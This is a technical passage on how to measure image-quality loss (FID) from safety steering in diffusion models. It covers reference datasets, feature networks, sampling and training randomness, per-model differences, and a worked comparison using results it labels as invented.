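Even with enough images, FID can get worse as the pictures get better. Lee and Pak found this on COCO when they increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran the same test on five other datasets to find out which properties of the reference images matter.

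They described each dataset with two numbers, both calculated from the same features as FID. To get the first, density, they took the negative logarithm of each real image's distance to its 80th nearest neighbour and averaged the results. Density is higher when the images are closer together. CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, has a density of −2.36, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 10.6. Flickr30K, a varied collection of photographs, has a density of −2.80 and a typical distance of about 16.4.

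The second number is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. The program measures the spread along each independent direction and converts these values into shares that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For example, two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

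The table shows how FID changed as more denoising steps improved the pictures, as measured by ImageReward. The last two columns show the share of the variation in FID that precision and recall could each explain alone.

| Reference data | Density | Effective rank | FID as pictures improve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | −2.36 | 1,220 | Improves | 95% | 0% |
| FFHQ | −2.48 | 1,243 | Improves | 99% | 67% |
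| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | Worsens | 68% | 83% |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | Worsens | 69% | 95% |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 | In between | 73% | 3% |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | Worsens | 31% | 85% |

On the two face datasets, FID improved as the pictures got better and followed precision closely. On the three broad photograph datasets, it worsened as the pictures got better and followed recall more closely. Density explained 71 per cent of the differences between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank explained 66 per cent. These percentages are rough, because there were only six datasets. MJHQ-30K also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it is less dense than COCO but its FID followed precision.

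Lee and Pak changed the number of steps rather than a safeguard, so their result applies to steering only by analogy. Still, if a safeguard makes images more varied but slightly rougher, it could improve FID on COCO and worsen it on portraits. The Safe Denoiser and Decoupled Safety Control both improved SAFREE's FID on COCO. Testing them on a denser dataset would help show whether the images themselves got better.

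A different metric doesn't solve the problem. The trends still differed between datasets when Lee and Pak used DINOv2 features, and when they replaced the FID formula with KID, an MMD-based distance. Density explained 83 per cent of the differences in the first case and 76 per cent in the second.

One recommendation is to use a dense dataset such as FFHQ, or to report density and effective rank along with FID. But FFHQ contains only portraits, so testing a safeguard on it alone would leave most benign prompts untested. Reporting results on both a dense and a broad dataset makes more sense.

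### The feature network

Steering can worsen the score from one feature network and improve the score from another, even on the same images. When Kirchhof and colleagues added SPELL to Latent Diffusion, FID worsened slightly, from 9.50 to 9.55, while FD-DINOv2 improved from 106.2 to 98.8. If a paper reported only one of these scores, its conclusion could depend on which one it used.

A network may also miss important differences between real and generated images. Nishankar and colleagues tested how well three networks could tell real brain scans from generated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The Inception network used for FID scored 0.555 and CLIP scored 0.582, both close to guessing. A network trained on medical scans scored 0.819.

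But the specialised network is less sensitive to some kinds of image damage. When Nishankar and colleagues put a black square in the middle of every generated scan, FID rose from 68.4 to 249.0, while M3, which uses the specialised network, rose only from 0.073 to 0.119. They see this as a strength because M3 responds less to artefacts unrelated to anatomy, but it would be a weakness when evaluating a safeguard that might blur or cover part of a body.

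CLIP features produced a different error. When compared with real brain scans, synthetic chest scans got a better CLIP-based MMD score than brain scans from a weak generator. FID ranked the two sets in the expected order. It is therefore safer to use at least two networks and report any disagreement.

### Chance in training and in sampling

Scoring the same model twice with different starting noise gives two different FIDs. Retraining the model with the same recipe but a different random seed usually changes FID more. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured both effects in *The FID Lottery*.

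One study trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a flow-matching model that generates ImageNet pictures from class labels. The copies had the same architecture, data and training time, but differed in their initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise added during training. Each copy generated ten batches of 50,000 images. The 250 FIDs, one per batch, ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

They then turned on CFG and searched for the guidance factor that gave the best FID for each combination of model and starting noise. The table shows the standard deviations with and without CFG, and their size relative to the mean.

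| | Without CFG | With tuned CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Mean FID | 34.74 | 7.42 |
| Between trained models | 0.438 (1.26%) | 0.050 (0.67%) |
| Between batches from one model | 0.137 (0.39%) | 0.027 (0.36%) |

Without CFG, retraining the model changed FID 3.2 times as much as resampling from it. Tuning the CFG factor roughly halved the relative spread in FID between trained models but hardly changed the relative spread between batches of samples from the same model. It also moved 8 of the 25 models by at least five places in the ranking.

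Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of training randomness at a time. Varying only the noise added during training produced 77 per cent of the full spread in FID between models. Varying only the initial weights produced 67 per cent, and varying only the order of the data produced 51 per cent. These effects overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. Larger models and longer training didn't remove the spread, which stayed at about 1 to 2 per cent of the mean FID.

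#### Which kind of chance matters for steering

A steering experiment normally uses the same trained network with and without the safeguard. Random variation in training affects both scores, so the relevant spread is the one between batches of generated images, which is smaller than the spread between training runs.

For two independent batches of 50,000 images generated without CFG, the standard deviation of the difference in FID is about 0.19. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference of up to about 0.38, or 1.1 per cent of the score, in 95 per cent of comparisons. If the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as sampling error usually is, the range for 10,000 images is about 2.5 per cent, or 0.6 points for an FID of 25.

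This estimate is only a rough guide for the nudity benchmark because it comes from a different model and dataset. On that benchmark, SAFREE raised FID by 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the Safe Denoiser lowered it by 2.74 points, which is too much for chance alone. Using the same starting noise for both runs should make the real uncertainty smaller than the estimate.

Training randomness matters when a researcher compares steering with a method that retrains the model, or wants to generalise from one trained network to others like it. A safeguard may also reduce image quality more on one network than on another trained with the same recipe. Neither subtracting the unsteered score nor generating more images from a single network reveals this difference. Dufour and colleagues didn't test any safeguards, so the size of this effect is unknown.

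Both runs need exactly the same CFG factor, because in their experiment, changing the factor by 0.05 near the best setting shifted FID about as much as generating a new batch of images did.

### One safeguard on six set-ups

How much a safeguard lowers image quality can depend far more on the model than on chance. Kirchhof and colleagues tested SPELL in six set-ups, using five models, one of them in two ways. They ran each set-up five times, using the same starting noise with and without SPELL. Their reference images came from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, for text prompts, and from ImageNet for class labels.

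| Model | Reference data | FID without SPELL | FID with SPELL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | CC12M | 9.50 | 9.55 | +1% |
| Simple Diffusion | CC12M | 19.88 | 19.96 | +0.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CC12M | 20.10 | 35.17 | +75% |
| EDMv2 | ImageNet | 3.38 | 3.46 | +2% |
| MDTv2 | ImageNet | 4.88 | 4.38 | −10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ImageNet | 22.25 | 38.71 | +74% |

For Latent Diffusion, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase, based on the spread between the five runs, is roughly 0 to 0.11, so the true increase may be close to zero. For Stable Diffusion 3 on CC12M, the interval is roughly 14.9 to 15.3, so chance can't explain the increase.

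Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference data. Stable Diffusion 3 was the only model not trained on the reference datasets. They argue that SPELL made its images more varied in ways the reference images don't vary, which would worsen FID even if the images were just as good.

That may be part of the reason, but SPELL also had a much stronger effect on this model. The Vendi score, which measures variety without reference images, rose by 26 and 38 per cent in the two Stable Diffusion 3 set-ups, compared with 7 per cent or less in the other four. Precision fell by 33 and 44 per cent, so many pictures no longer resembled anything in the reference data. We can't tell from these scores whether those pictures were damaged or were good but unfamiliar. People could judge a sample of the pictures, or the researchers could compare the models at settings where SPELL increases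 variety by the same amount.

According to the paper's abstract, SPELL improves diversity while affecting FID "only marginally". This is accurate for three of the six set-ups, and in a fourth FID improved. But FID rose by about three-quarters in both set-ups with Stable Diffusion 3, the model most like the general-purpose generators that people use with their own prompts. The experiment used SPELL only to push generated images apart, and steering away from a fixed set of protected images could affect image quality differently.

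#### Other evidence that the model matters

The same DVE settings can worsen FID on one model and improve it on another. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that corrects even small movements towards the unwanted concept. It raised FID from 21.32 to 23.66 on FLUX.1-dev but lowered it from 22.94 to 19.66 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both tests used 10,000 COCO images, so a small sample can't explain the improvement. The CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 28.60 on FLUX.1-dev and from 31.85 to 31.30 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the better FID doesn't mean that the pictures followed their prompts better.

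Tan and colleagues' steering with CLIP likewise hardly changed FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but nearly doubled it on Stable Diffusion 3. Steering doesn't always do more harm on newer models, though, since the Safe Denoiser caused no such increase on Stable Diffusion 3.

Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, changed the sampling process without steering it towards or away from anything. Khan raised the noise level several times during each run, by smaller and smaller amounts, instead of lowering it at every step. With 100 network evaluations on CIFAR10, this worsened FID by 1.31 points on a DDPM and 0.04 on a flow-matching model, and made no measurable difference on EDM.

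Khan argues that the size of the penalty reflects errors in the denoiser. Raising the noise level makes the network repeat part of the denoising, and a less accurate network adds more error each time. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but if this one holds, a safeguard that pushes images off their normal sampling path would also reduce image quality more in a less accurate model. Researchers would then have to measure the loss of quality from steering separately for each model.

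### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer wants to compare two safeguards against nudity, A and B, on one text-to-image model. The developer first adjusts the strength of each safeguard until its attack success rate is 10 per cent, and has people check a sample of the images. With 1,000 adversarial prompts, the margin of error for each rate is about 2 percentage points.

For the benign prompts, the developer chooses 10,000 COCO captions and generates one picture per caption with the unsteered model, with A and with B. The starting noise, sampler, number of steps, CFG factor and image-processing software are the same for all three. The developer runs the test five times, with new starting noise each time, for a total of 150,000 pictures. At the 3.18 seconds per picture that Kim and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4, this would take about five and a half days on one graphics card.

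Here are some invented results for A:

| Run | Unsteered FID | FID with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 25.4 | 0.5 |

The average loss in image quality is 0.58 points. Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.86. Using the difference within each run narrows it to 0.48 to 0.68, because the steered and unsteered scores tend to rise and fall together. The developer should also compare A with B run by run, instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

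These intervals account for random variation in sampling but not for the bias from having too few images. To check for bias, the developer can recalculate the differences with only 5,000 images from each run. If they change noticeably or reverse sign, the test needs more images.

Generating new pictures for each run is also safer than the bootstrap, a common shortcut that repeatedly resamples the same pictures. Nishankar and colleagues show that the bootstrap can fail when two sets have the same distribution. They measured a distance of 0 between two groups of real scans, but the bootstrap gave an interval of 0.0010 to 0.0026. The same error could make a harmless safeguard appear to reduce image quality when its pictures are compared directly with the unsteered model's.

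The developer then repeats the comparison with two other references, a set of portraits with matching captions and a separate batch of pictures from the unsteered model. All three references exclude unwanted images. Scoring against each reference with both Inception and DINOv2 gives six estimates of the quality loss for each safeguard. The developer should report all six, because some could show a loss and others a gain, which an average could hide.

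Finally, the developer repeats the test on a second model, preferably one with a different architecture and training set. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Same number of images | Direct evidence from Nishankar and colleagues and a proof by Chong and Forsyth |
| Several sampling runs | Direct evidence from Dufour and colleagues |
| Same starting noise | Kirchhof and colleagues do this, but the narrower interval for FID is an inference |
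| Recalculating with half the images | An inference from the evidence on bias |
| Several reference datasets | Direct evidence for denoising steps from Lee and Pak, and an inference for safeguards |
| References without unwanted images | Koulischer and colleagues do this, and the reason follows from the FID formula |
| Several feature networks | Direct evidence from Kirchhof and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues |
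| Equal protection | Researchers have compared methods at equal variety, and applying this to safeguards is an inference |
| More than one model | Direct evidence from Kirchhof and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues |

A developer with less computing time could do fewer repeats and use the time to test the second model instead. In the SPELL tests, FID varied by at most about 1 per cent between runs, while the effect of steering ranged from 10 per cent better to 75 per cent worse, depending on the model.
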